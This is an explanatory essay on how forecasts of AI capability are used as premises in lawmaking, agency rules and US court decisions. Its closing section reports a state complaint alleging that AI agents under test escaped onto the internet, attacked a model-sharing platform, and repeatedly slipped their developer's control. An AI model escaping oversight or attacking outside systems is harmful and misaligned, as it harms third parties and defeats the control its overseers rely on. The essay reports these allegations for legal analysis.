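# How Forecasts of AI Capability Are Used as Premises in Law and Policy

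## What it means to rest a rule on a forecast

A capability forecast is a prediction that artificial intelligence (AI) will be able to do a stated thing. It may include a probability or a date, and a forecast that gives a date or range of dates is also called a capability timeline. Legislators, regulators, judges and commentators use such forecasts as premises when they accept a prediction as true, or likely enough, and conclude from it what the law should be today. Lawmakers have done this in transport statutes for self-driving cars, in European Union policy, and in Californian and federal bills on the most capable AI models. Predictions about AI have also figured in the search case against Google and in copyright suits. Forecasts are used to support both making new rules and leaving an industry alone.

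Many ordinary laws deal with future events. Building codes, for example, are written with future fires in mind, but the people who write them can draw on a century of past fires. There is no such record for something no machine has yet done, so a legislator who wants to act before the capability exists has to rely on someone's prediction. It therefore matters what was predicted and how much of the prediction was carried into the statute unchanged.

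### The parts of a forecast

A complete forecast has a capability, a date, a probability, a source and a method. Many forecasts in public debate lack two or three of these. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, contains one with all five. It comes from the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records at predicting world events. In April and May 2026, the institute asked them about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as a commercial system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% probability that most panelists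 will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

A reader in a hurry takes away "2050". But that year is the midpoint only for the futures in which AGI arrives at all. Multiplying by 0.8 gives a chance of about 40% by 2050 and about 20% by 2039. (The multiplication is rough, since each figure is a median over people who answered differently.)

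Some forecasts pool opinions through surveys, and others extend a trend. For example, METR, a research organisation, measures how long a software task, in hours of skilled human work, an AI model can complete with 80% success, and a forecaster can extend the curve of past results. Doing so assumes that the curve will keep its shape and that it measures the quantity relevant to the law. A third method is to write a scenario. *AI 2027*, by the AI Futures Project (whose authors have since changed their own dates), told a detailed, quantified story of AI progress from 2025 through 2027. The writer Benjamin Todd (2026) points out in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the story followed the path its authors thought most likely, which ran earlier than the middle of their range, so quoting its dates as even odds is a misreading. Company executives also make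 forecasts, often without giving a method. Their statements deserve some weight because they may have seen unreleased systems, but also some discounting because they may be raising money.

### The argument in five premises

However good the forecast, it supplies only the first step of an argument for a rule. Written out, the argument runs:

1. The capability will arrive by a certain date.
2. It will cause a stated harm, or bring a stated benefit.
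3. A rule made later would come too late.
4. This rule, made now, would help.
5. What the rule costs is worth bearing.

Two legislators can accept the same forecast and use it to argue for different laws. Suppose both believe that by 2030 AI will be able to treat most outpatients without a doctor. One argues for licensing such systems now, before clinics come to depend on them. The other argues for repealing the requirement that a doctor sign every prescription, so that patients do not wait years for cheap care. They disagree about what happens in clinics, how fast a legislature can move, and whether licensing works, and benchmark scores will not settle any of those questions.

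The premises also require witnesses with different expertise. A machine-learning researcher may know a lot about the first and very little about the third, which concerns parliamentary calendars, agency staffing and litigation. Debates over AI bills can spend so long on the first premise that the others go unexamined.

### The lead-time test

The third premise turns on lead time, the time from deciding on a rule to the rule being in force and working. Suppose a legislature can act now or wait until the capability is in view. If the capability arrives late enough for a later rule to work, waiting has lost nothing. If it arrives sooner, a legislature that waited suffers the whole harm, and one that acted early avoids some share of it. Acting early costs something in both cases. So acting now is favoured when

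p × H × e > C

where p is the chance that the capability arrives before a later rule could work, H is the harm, e is the share of the harm that the early rule averts, and C is the cost of acting early.

Let H be 100 and C be 6, in any common unit, and let e be 0.5. If p is 0.2, then p × H × e is 10, which exceeds C and favours acting. If p is 0.1, the product is 5, which is too low to favour acting. The break-even value of p is C / (H × e), or 0.12. Two legislators with estimates on either side of 0.12 would both be right to call the capability unlikely, but only the one with the higher estimate would have a reason to legislate.

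Because p depends on both the technology and the lead time, the same forecast can support acting early on one kind of rule and waiting on another. On the LEAP figures, p is about 0.2 for a measure that would take until 2039 to work, such as a treaty or the rebuilding of a public system, and far smaller for a rule that an agency could have working within a year. A regulator with standing powers and competent staff can therefore wait for evidence in cases where a slow legislature has to act before it arrives.

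The test reduces the harm to one number and treats a small chance of a huge loss as equal to a large chance of a modest one. It also requires a value for p, which is often what is in dispute. (Minimax regret, a rule from decision theory, does not require p; it chooses the option whose worst shortfall is smallest.) The test is useful for showing which disagreements affect the decision. If C were 3 instead of 6, both legislators would act despite their disagreement about timelines.

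### Early ignorance and late weakness

The standard argument for legislating on forecasts, rather than waiting for better information, comes from *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) by David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy. Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012) quotes him: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". He added that by the time the need is plain, change has become expensive and slow. Scholars call this the Collingridge dilemma. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, describes how change becomes harder as people and institutions adjust their behaviour around the technology, and as groups with an interest in keeping it form and obstruct control.

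In the lead-time test, waiting improves the estimates of p and H, but e shrinks and C grows. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that after some years the harm of 100 is certain, so p is 1. By then e has fallen from 0.5 to 0.1 because the technology is everywhere, and C has risen from 6 to 15 because a rule would now disrupt so many people. The left side is 10, which is less than C, so the legislature's best course is to do nothing even though it now knows the harm is certain.

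The dilemma is a tendency, and some technologies are exceptions. A company can change a product overnight if it runs on the company's own servers, but a road network takes much longer to change. Early rules also create groups with an interest in keeping them. Licence holders, for example, will defend a licensing scheme after the forecast behind it has failed. C should include this entrenchment, which advocates of acting early tend to leave out. Collingridge himself advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct.

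### How a forecast hardens in use

The dilemma is a legitimate reason for lawmakers to use forecasts, but forecasts get distorted as people repeat them. "May" becomes "will", the probability is dropped, and after a few rounds of quotation nobody remembers who made the prediction or how. This can happen without anyone lying. Suppose a news story takes the 40% chance of AGI by 2050 from the LEAP figures and reports that experts expect AGI by 2050. A witness then tells a committee that AGI will be here by mid-century, and the committee's bill opens with a finding that AGI is coming.

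Leaving out the probability is the same as setting p to 1. In the worked example, the left side then comes to 50, so a rule costing eight times as much would still pass. Opponents of regulation make the opposite mistake when they dismiss a capability as science fiction. This sets p to 0, so no rule would pass, however little it cost.

Even the report that first publishes a forecast can misstate it. The original LEAP white paper reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world of 2030 would most resemble a scenario of "rapid" AI progress. The pseudonymous blogger titotal showed, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, that the survey had actually asked what share of LEAP panelists would choose "rapid" in 2030. The two answers can differ. Suppose someone thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance, expects the panel to recognise it nine times in ten, and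 expects the panel to mistake slower progress for rapid two times in ten. That person should put the chance of the panel choosing "rapid" at 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%. At least one respondent admitted to misreading the question. The institute corrected its wording but maintained that the error had no large effect on the report's main findings, and titotal agrees that it concerned one question out of 18. But that question was one of the few about AI progress in general, and so one of those policymakers are most likely to quote.

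*If and Then*, by the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2007), gives the best-known account of this hardening, in an attack on the ethics of nanotechnology and human enhancement. An "if and then" statement opens with a possible development and continues with a consequence that demands attention now, as if the development were no longer in doubt. Nordmann calls this foreshortening the conditional. In one of his examples, if machines come to act more and more on their own, legislators must rewrite criminal law so that courts can punish the machines themselves. Another comes from the draft minutes of a workshop on brain–computer interfaces. Patients could transmit 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 a few years later, and "assuming a similar rate of progress" they might communicate at the speed of natural speech by 2020. The minutes contain no endorsement or criticism of the assumption, and readers are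 left with a date. Nordmann also doubted that the bit rate measured the right thing, since spelling out letters by concentrating is not an early stage of transmitting thoughts.

He also argued that ethical concern is scarce, so people who direct it at remote futures neglect the technologies already changing their lives. His further complaint was that the burden of proof is reversed, with sceptics having to show that something is impossible before they are excused from preparing for it. He contrasted this with global warming, where the public and politicians first satisfied themselves that the trend was real and then looked for ways to slow it.

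Rebecca Roache, also a philosopher, replied in 2008 that critics were wrong to target speculation. She argued that a ban on discussing improbable scenarios would leave the newest science without ethical guidance and rule out some of the most valuable work ethicists do. If an outcome is bad enough, ordinary cost-benefit reasoning justifies preparing for it even when it is very unlikely. The lead-time test supports her argument, since a harm of 10,000 with a p of 0.002 gives the same result, 10, as a harm of 100 with a p of 0.2.

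Her reply answers the complaint about remoteness better than the one about credulity. Few forecasters can tell a probability of 0.002 from one of 0.0002, yet at the lower figure the left side falls to 1 and the case for acting fails. When H is enormous, the decision therefore depends on a difference in probability that nobody can justify. Nordmann's scarcity argument still applies, but in a smaller role, because the hearings and staff time that a speculative bill uses up are part of C.

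Nordmann's own judgments about which futures are credible have held up only in part, however. He counted as incredible Nick Bostrom's suggestion that we should consider the possibility of intelligent machines within 50 years. Nordmann was right that failing to prove something impossible does not make it probable. But calling a future incredible is also a forecast, and the median expert on the LEAP panel now gives a date within Bostrom's 50 years. Armin Grunwald, reviewing the dispute later, accepted speculation in thinking about technology as long as the people speculating first make clear what kind of knowledge they are claiming. For a capability forecast, that means stating the parts that are lost in hardening.

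Sometimes the forecast behind a rule doesn't come from a forecaster. Kieran Tranter, a legal scholar, argued in 2011 that writing on law and technology is "thoroughly speculative" and takes its futures from science fiction. He drew on legal scholarship about early space technology, IVF and virtual worlds, according to the abstract reprinted in *Science Fiction as Spur to Law* (2012). In *From Law and Technology to Law as Technology*, a chapter of his 2018 book, he extended the point to lawmaking. After scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned Dolly the sheep, legislators, health departments and law reform commissions saw in her a future they had to stop, and statutes on cloning and stem cells followed. *The Robot and Human Futures* (Goding and Tranter, 2023) traces lawyers' picture of robots to the artificial beings of twentieth-century fiction.

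Tranter wants lawyers to engage more thoroughly with science fiction, not give it up, and *Jurisprudence of the Future* (Green, Travis and Tranter, 2022) treats it as a resource for imagining better law. A prediction that originates in fiction can still be true. But a novel depicts a capability and a harm vividly without attaching a probability, and its readers do not expect one. A premise that enters a debate this way never had a date or method that could be lost as people repeat it.

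### How AI forecasts have fared

Forecasts with dates and numbers can be checked, and most of them underestimated progress over the 18 months to October 2026. By Todd's scoring, superforecasters and the general public underestimated it the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic, but anyone who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well.

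| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
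| AI solves an open problem of Millennium Prize rank | AI researchers, surveyed December 2024: about 2054 | Solution announced in September 2026, formal validation still to come |

Todd was more bullish than most on the two benchmarks in the table, but his forecasts were still far too low. He gives two reasons. First, nobody could tell in early 2025 whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often chose a forecast between the fast trend and the slow one. Second, he expected the step after 10% to be something like 12%, but on a steady logarithmic curve, a benchmark that goes from 2% to 4% takes an equal step when it goes from 10% to 20%.

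Todd had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so he is not a disinterested judge, although anyone can look up the benchmark results. A more important limit is that he scored forecasts over only one period of rapid acceleration. Forecasts over shorter periods did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that median predictions for that year were mostly close, with 40% forecast on FrontierMath against 40.7% achieved. The one large miss was on a cybersecurity test, where forecasters again underestimated progress, this time by 20 points. *AI 2027* overestimated the pace of progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, put real progress at roughly 65% of its pace, a figure they raised to about 75% in July.

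The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores a 2022 tournament with 169 experts and superforecasters. On four measures of AI progress, including a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. Using the superforecasters' average as p in the worked example gives 4.9, so the legislature waits, while using the experts' average gives 12.3, so it acts.

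Lawmakers would not always get a better estimate by starting from an expert forecast and raising it. In the same tournament, both groups expected too much of climate technology, and experts overestimated the carbon dioxide that machines would capture from the air in 2024 by a factor of 60. Over all 38 questions with known answers, the two groups were about equally accurate, and neither group's individual forecasters beat a simple formula that extended the current trend.

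Accuracy about capabilities may also be a poor guide to the second premise, the harm or benefit. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and he judges that they were right, though they greatly underestimated progress in mathematics over the same months. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between short-run accuracy and beliefs about catastrophic risk by 2100. A legislator therefore learns little from forecasters' records on benchmarks about whom to trust on a disaster decades away.

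## How courts test predictions made by legislatures, agencies and experts

Judges ask whether the person relying on a forecast had good enough grounds, and rarely decide whether the forecast is right. The standard depends on who is predicting and what they want the court to do. In some fields an American legislature may act on a guess, while a private plaintiff who fears the same event may not get a hearing. The same forecast of AI capability, backed by the same evidence, can therefore be enough in one case but not in another.

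### Expert witnesses

A forecast usually reaches an American jury through an expert witness, and the judge first decides whether the jury may hear it. In federal court, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the party calling the expert to show that it is "more likely than not" that the expert's knowledge will help the jury, the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data, it comes from reliable principles and methods, and the opinion applies those methods reliably to the case. The words "more likely than not" were added in December 2023, after six years of committee work that the committee's reporter recounts in *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (2024). According to *Rule 702 Expert Testimony After the 2023 Amendments*, too many judges had treated reliability as a formality and left the rest to the jury.

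The "more likely than not" standard applies to the expert's method, not to the predicted event. An expert may tell a jury that an event has a 3% chance of happening if the judge finds it more likely than not that the method behind the estimate is sound.

The Daubert standard for expert testimony comes from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a suit over birth defects that two families blamed on an anti-nausea drug. The Supreme Court suggested that judges consider whether the expert's theory can be tested and has been, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often the method errs, whether standards govern its use, and whether specialists generally accept it. The list is flexible, and the Court later extended it to experts who are not scientists.

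A capability timeline does badly on most of these factors. A court cannot wait until 2050 to test a forecast about 2050. The error rate is unknown because nobody has a collection of old AGI forecasts whose dates have passed. Forecasts a few years ahead do have a record, but an opposing lawyer could cite the superforecasters' poor results in the 2022 tournament. There is also no agreed procedure for turning a curve of past test results into a date. General acceptance is hard to show, since even the median expert on the LEAP panel spreads the likely dates over decades.

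A court could admit narrower testimony, such as a projection of METR's curve of software tasks one year ahead. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court allowed judges to exclude an opinion when the gap between it and the data is too wide. The task measurements support a claim about software tasks next year, but there are several such gaps between them and a prediction that AI will replace most lawyers by 2030.

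State courts have their own versions of the test. In *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012), a small maker of dental implants, whose profit in 1998 was about $100,000, claimed that a mishandled clinical trial had cost it between $200 million and more than $1 billion in profits. Its expert assumed that the company would have joined the handful of world leaders because its product was so innovative. California's Supreme Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude the testimony. Every claim for lost profits needs a prediction, but this expert had no comparable company to base one on. Anyone forecasting a capability that no machine has yet shown has a similar problem.

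A court came closest to applying Rule 702 to a forecast of advanced AI in Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI, which claimed that the company had breached its duties as a charity. Musk's only expert on AI technology was Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at UC Berkeley. Local News Matters reported that, at a pretrial hearing, OpenAI's lawyer attacked Russell's estimate that AGI would pose a 1 to 3% risk to human existence each year for ten years, which compounds to about 10 to 26% over the decade. The lawyer argued that the estimate had no scientific basis and might make jurors fear for their own families. Musk's side replied that it was citing industry leaders' estimates only to show that a risk existed. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers expected to admit Russell's opinions in general but agreed to look at that estimate again.

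The judge kept testimony about AI extinction out of the trial. NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* reports that when Musk's lawyer insisted the risks were real, she answered, "I believe you may believe that," and said it did not matter. Her reported remarks were about relevance. The jury had to decide what OpenAI had promised and whether it had kept its word, and the odds of extinction had no bearing on either question. The court therefore never ruled on the method behind the 1 to 3% figure.

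According to The Durango Herald, Russell did make a different prediction in court, that whichever company reached AGI first "would have a very big advantage". eWeek's *Stuart Russell's 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk's OpenAI Case* judged that his testimony gave jurors a serious account of the race for AGI but did not show that OpenAI had broken any particular commitment. Musk lost, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that he would appeal.

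### Legislatures and general facts

A legislature does not have to satisfy Rule 702. The reason is a distinction between adjudicative and legislative facts that the administrative law scholar Kenneth Culp Davis drew in 1942. Adjudicative facts are about what the parties did, when, and with what intent. Legislative facts are general facts about the world that help someone decide what the law should be, such as whether television violence makes children aggressive. The federal rule on judicial notice, which limits the facts a judge may accept without proof, covers only adjudicative facts. For legislative facts, judges may read briefs, reports and articles as they see fit.

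A capability forecast offered in defence of a statute is a legislative fact. It can reach a judge in a footnote to an outside group's brief, with no witness to cross-examine. Errors such as misquoting a survey or omitting a forecast's probability are more likely to go unnoticed there than in testimony from an expert who must explain the method under questioning.

How closely a court examines a legislature's prediction depends on the right at stake. For ordinary economic regulation, the Constitution requires almost no evidence. In *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993), a case about cable licensing, the Supreme Court wrote that a legislative choice may rest on "rational speculation unsupported by evidence or empirical data". This test would probably apply to a statute requiring AI developers to buy insurance, or to one shielding them from liability because AI will soon cure diseases. In such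 cases, a legislative finding (a statement of fact written into a bill to explain why it is needed) is useful but not necessary.

When a law burdens speech, judges ask for evidence to support the predictions behind it. The leading case concerned a 1992 statute that made cable companies carry local broadcast channels. Congress had predicted that cable companies would otherwise drop the channels and that many stations would decline or fail. In 1994 the Supreme Court sent the case back for a fuller record. After 18 months of fact-finding, the Court upheld the law by five votes to four in *Turner Broadcasting System Inc. v. F.C.C* (1997). Judges must defer to a predictive judgment, meaning a legislature's conclusion about the future, and check only that Congress "has drawn reasonable inferences based on substantial evidence", so the law could stand without proof that the stations would have failed.

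Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, dissenting in *Turner Broadcasting System, Inc. v. FCC*, accepted that judges owe deference to predictions but thought the majority had misapplied the test. She said judges still have an independent duty to examine the interests that the government invokes. She and the majority were reading the same record, so deference settles who bears the risk of an uncertain forecast but not how closely a judge should examine the evidence.

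The cable statute in *Turner* applied regardless of what a channel broadcast. A law that restricts speech because of its content faces a much stricter test. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), California defended a ban on selling violent video games to minors by citing *Turner* and arguing that the legislature could predict harm from conflicting psychological studies. The Court rejected this argument. It held that California had to identify an actual problem and show a direct causal link between the games and harm to minors, and that because the state bore the risk of uncertainty, "ambiguous proof will not suffice". The studies showed only correlation, and the effects they found were small and about the same as those of watching cartoons.

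Justice Stephen Breyer dissented and would have deferred to the legislature on the science. Justice Samuel Alito agreed with the result but not the reasoning. He thought his colleagues had assumed too quickly that video games resemble books, and his opinion mentioned forecasts that players would soon feel physical sensations through special vests. The Supreme Court's ruling did not depend on these capability forecasts.

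### Security predictions and TikTok

In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the *Turner* test to a prediction about national security. A 2024 statute barred American companies from distributing TikTok unless its Chinese parent, ByteDance, gave up control. The government predicted that China would use the app to gather data on some 170 million American users. TikTok did not seriously dispute how much data it collected, but argued that China was unlikely to demand the data because it had better ways of getting such information.

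The justices answered by quoting the first *Turner* decision, that "Sound policymaking often requires legislators to forecast future events". They found that even if China had not yet used ByteDance in this way, TikTok had not shown that it was unreasonable to infer that China might. No one estimated how likely that was. The evidence consisted of Chinese laws that oblige companies to hand over data and a years-long Chinese effort to build datasets on Americans. All nine justices voted to uphold the statute. Justice Neil Gorsuch, concurring, wrote that such judgments involve "large elements of prophecy", quoting a 1948 opinion, but he found the record compelling.

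The TikTok ruling gives defenders of AI legislation some support, but less than it first appears to. The capacity to do harm already existed, because the app was collecting the data and Chinese law let the government demand it. Only the decision to use that capacity lay in the future. Defenders of a law based on a forecast of AI capability must also justify the prediction that the capacity will exist.

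The government also predicted that China would secretly manipulate what Americans saw on TikTok. The Court did not rely on this prediction, because it concluded that Congress would have passed the law over data collection alone. Gorsuch welcomed that choice, remarking that what one person calls covert manipulation another may call "editorial discretion". The decision would therefore offer little support for a statute based on forecasts of highly persuasive AI. The Court also stressed that its holding was narrow, and it decided the case within about a month of TikTok's application.

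### Challenges to state AI laws

As of early December 2026, no published ruling appears to decide whether a forecast of advanced AI can justify a statute, or to resolve a challenge to a state law on frontier models (the most capable general models at a given time). Judges have weighed predictions about AI in narrower settings. The judge in the Google search case, for example, rejected one expert's forecast. In copyright cases, judges must estimate future harm to a market when they decide whether unlicensed copying qualifies as fair use.

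The state AI laws that have reached court mostly deal with present conduct. xAI, Musk's AI company, challenged a California statute that requires developers to disclose what is in their training data. A district judge refused to block it, and the state has asked the Ninth Circuit to affirm, arguing that transparency is "an important governmental interest", according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. That is the language of the *Turner* test, but California's interest is in informing consumers now. In Colorado, the Justice Department joined xAI's suit against the state's AI Act, and the attorney general of Colorado agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court ruled on a request to block it, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

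xAI also sued over Minnesota's ban on AI tools that generate fake nude images of people. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* reports that the judge refused an injunction in September 2026, mainly because xAI had waited three months after the law passed before suing and had shown no irreparable harm. xAI has appealed.

### Agencies

Agencies make predictions more often than legislatures do, and they have to give reasons. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs most federal agencies, a court sets aside a decision that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". A decision passes this test if the agency examined the relevant evidence and explained how that evidence led to its conclusion.

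The Supreme Court applied the most lenient version of the test in *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983). When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed reactors, it assumed that permanently buried nuclear waste would release no radiation into the environment, although no permanent repository existed. The Court upheld the assumption without dissent and wrote that judges must be at their most deferential when an agency makes predictions "at the frontiers of science". It also upheld the assumption because the commission had openly discussed the uncertainty, the assumption served a limited purpose, and cautious estimates elsewhere in the same calculation offset it. More than forty years later, the United States still has no permanent repository for commercial reactor fuel, so the forecast remains untested.

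Judges apply the same standard to an agency that predicts a rule will do no good. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*, decided less than three weeks after *Baltimore Gas*, the federal car safety agency had scrapped a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts because it predicted that drivers would detach the belts. The Court sent the decision back because the agency had never considered requiring airbags alone and had dismissed the belts too quickly. It said an agency could not justify its decision just by reciting that the future was uncertain. In *FCC v. Prometheus Radio Project* (2021), the Court unanimously upheld looser limits on media ownership, which the communications regulator had predicted would do little harm to ownership by women and minorities. The regulator's data were thin, but it had asked the public for better evidence and received hardly any.

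Some statutes require more. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration cut the permitted level of benzene, a cause of leukaemia, from 10 parts per million of workplace air to 1. It reasoned that no level of a carcinogen is known to be safe, so the limit should be as low as industry could manage. The Supreme Court struck the limit down in the *Benzene* case (1980). Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for four justices, read the statute as requiring the agency to show first that existing exposure more likely than not posed a significant risk. He wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a glass of chlorinated water is plainly not significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from breathing petrol fumes significant. The agency did not need certainty, and it could lean towards caution when interpreting the data. It later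 quantified the risk and adopted the same limit in 1987.

*Baltimore Gas* and *Benzene* can be reconciled because only one of the agencies had made an estimate. In *Baltimore Gas*, the nuclear commission had explained its estimate, so the judges could defer to it. In *Benzene*, the workplace agency had relied on a general assumption instead. A regulator who restricts AI models because no level of capability is known to be safe would be repeating the argument that failed in *Benzene* in 1980, at least under a statute with similar wording.

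A statute's wording has mattered more since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), in which the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies on what a statute means. Judges now decide for themselves whether a law allows an agency to act on a remote risk. They still defer to the agency's estimate of that risk, as the Court confirmed in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). An appeals court had found the environmental review of an 88-mile railway in Utah inadequate because it did not fully analyse the oil drilling and refining that the line might encourage. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that judges should accept an agency's choices about how far ahead to look if they fall "within a broad zone of reasonableness". However, the environmental review statute only requires agencies to study consequences, so the ruling does not show how much evidence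 would justify a prohibition.

### An export rule whose predictions no court tested

Some agency forecasts do not get even this review. On January 13, 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department announced the AI Diffusion Rule, formally the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It extended licensing of advanced AI chips to most of the world, with exemptions for close allies and caps for many other countries. It also put the first export controls on model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Those controls applied to unpublished models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A legal line drawn at an amount of computation is called a compute threshold.

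In the preamble, the bureau predicted that the most advanced models could help adversaries develop weapons of mass destruction, carry out powerful cyberattacks and improve military planning, but it did not state the odds of these events. On the basis of this prediction, it determined that the controls were necessary for national security and foreign policy. A second prediction was implicit in the design of the controls, namely that limiting access to chips would slow adversaries down rather than send buyers to other suppliers.

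An exporter who doubted either prediction had almost no way to challenge it. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most export decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, including the duty to consult the public before making a rule and the sections that let courts set aside arbitrary decisions. Exporters can still claim that a decision is unconstitutional or that the agency plainly exceeded its powers. Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company that the bureau had put on a trade blacklist, made the second kind of claim, and in 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington found it unlikely to succeed. A court hearing such a claim asks whether Congress gave the agency the power, so the quality of the forecast hardly matters.

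Exporters had until May 15, 2025, 120 days after publication, to comply with most of the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advanced Compute Resources*. On May 13, the bureau announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The new officials' claim that the rule would have stifled American innovation and burdened companies with paperwork was also a forecast, and the same statute protected it from review.

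### Plaintiffs who fear a future harm

Someone who expects a catastrophe might sue rather than wait for a legislature to act. To have standing in federal court, a plaintiff must show an injury that has happened or is about to happen. *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013) is the strictest modern statement of this requirement. Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a surveillance statute because they expected the government to intercept their conversations with people abroad. An appeals court let the case proceed because it found an "objectively reasonable likelihood" of interception. The Supreme Court reversed by five votes to four, holding that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending".

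The majority counted five things the government would have to do: target the plaintiffs' contacts, choose this statute over its other powers, persuade a special court to approve, intercept something, and catch the plaintiffs' own words. If each step has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all five happening is 33%. The plaintiffs had also spent money on precautions, such as flying abroad to talk in person, but the Court held that people cannot create standing by paying to avoid a harm that is too speculative.

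In a footnote the Court acknowledged that it had sometimes accepted a "substantial risk" of harm instead, and later decisions treat this as an alternative, though still demanding, standard. *Clapper* and the TikTok case both depended on a prediction that a government would secretly collect people's communications or data: the United States in *Clapper* and China in the TikTok case. The Court accepted that possibility as grounds for Congress to force a sale, but not as grounds for the *Clapper* plaintiffs even to bring a suit, which shows how much depends on who relies on the prediction.

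A suit to stop the training of a dangerous model would depend on a similar chain. The developer must finish the model, its safeguards must fail, the failure must injure this plaintiff, and a court order must be able to prevent it. In *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?*, Law360 asked lawyers about such a suit after AI executives had described their own technology as a possible threat to humanity, and the lawyers answered "not so fast". The best precedent for such a plaintiff is probably *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), in which the Supreme Court let a state sue over climate change. But Massachusetts could show that it was already losing coastline, and courts give states some favour in such cases that they do not give private plaintiffs.

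### When a company's own warnings count against it

After a harm has happened, standing is rarely a problem, and an earlier forecast becomes evidence of what the defendant should have expected. A company is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care against a kind of harm that a reasonable company would have foreseen. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, Judge Learned Hand wrote that failing to take precautions is careless if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precautions, P the probability of harm and L its size. This is close to the lead-time test, but applied to the developer instead of the legislature. Under both tests, the harm need not have been likely.

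A developer that has published warnings will find it hard to argue that P was zero. Such warnings are also easier to put before a jury than an expert's forecast. The hearsay rule does not exclude a party's own statements when its opponent offers them, and the opponent needs to show only that the developer knew of the danger, not that it used a reliable method.

California is now making an argument of this kind. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed that November, calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, removed safeguards from models during testing, and missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that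 agents had escaped. It also alleges that the company admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times in tests. No court has ruled on these allegations.

Bonta sued under California's Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance, and is seeking an injunction, restitution and penalties of $2,500 per violation (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). He did not plead negligence, which has foreseeability as a formal element in a way that neither of his claims does. Foreseeability still matters because California courts have required knowledge of the hazard in some nuisance cases, notably one against makers of lead paint, and because Bonta says OpenAI misled the public about its precautions. Florida's June 2026 suit over harms to ChatGPT users includes a negligence claim, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led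 lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*.

The value of the old warnings as evidence depends on the risk they described. A warning that criminals will use AI to break into computers differs somewhat from a warning that a developer's own agents will do so during a test, and OpenAI could argue that it foresaw only the first. The alleged signs in the weeks before the attack are better evidence because they concern the same agents. The 80 incidents help show foreseeability only so far as they came before July. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a challenge that "every major AI lab" has identified. That may be a fair complaint about selective enforcement, but it would weaken any argument that the attack was unforeseeable if the other labs identified the problem beforehand.

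Bonta also quotes current and former OpenAI employees on the risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". This forecast has no probability and only a vague date, so an expert would struggle to get it admitted under Rule 702. In the complaint, it supports the case for an injunction by suggesting that worse may follow.

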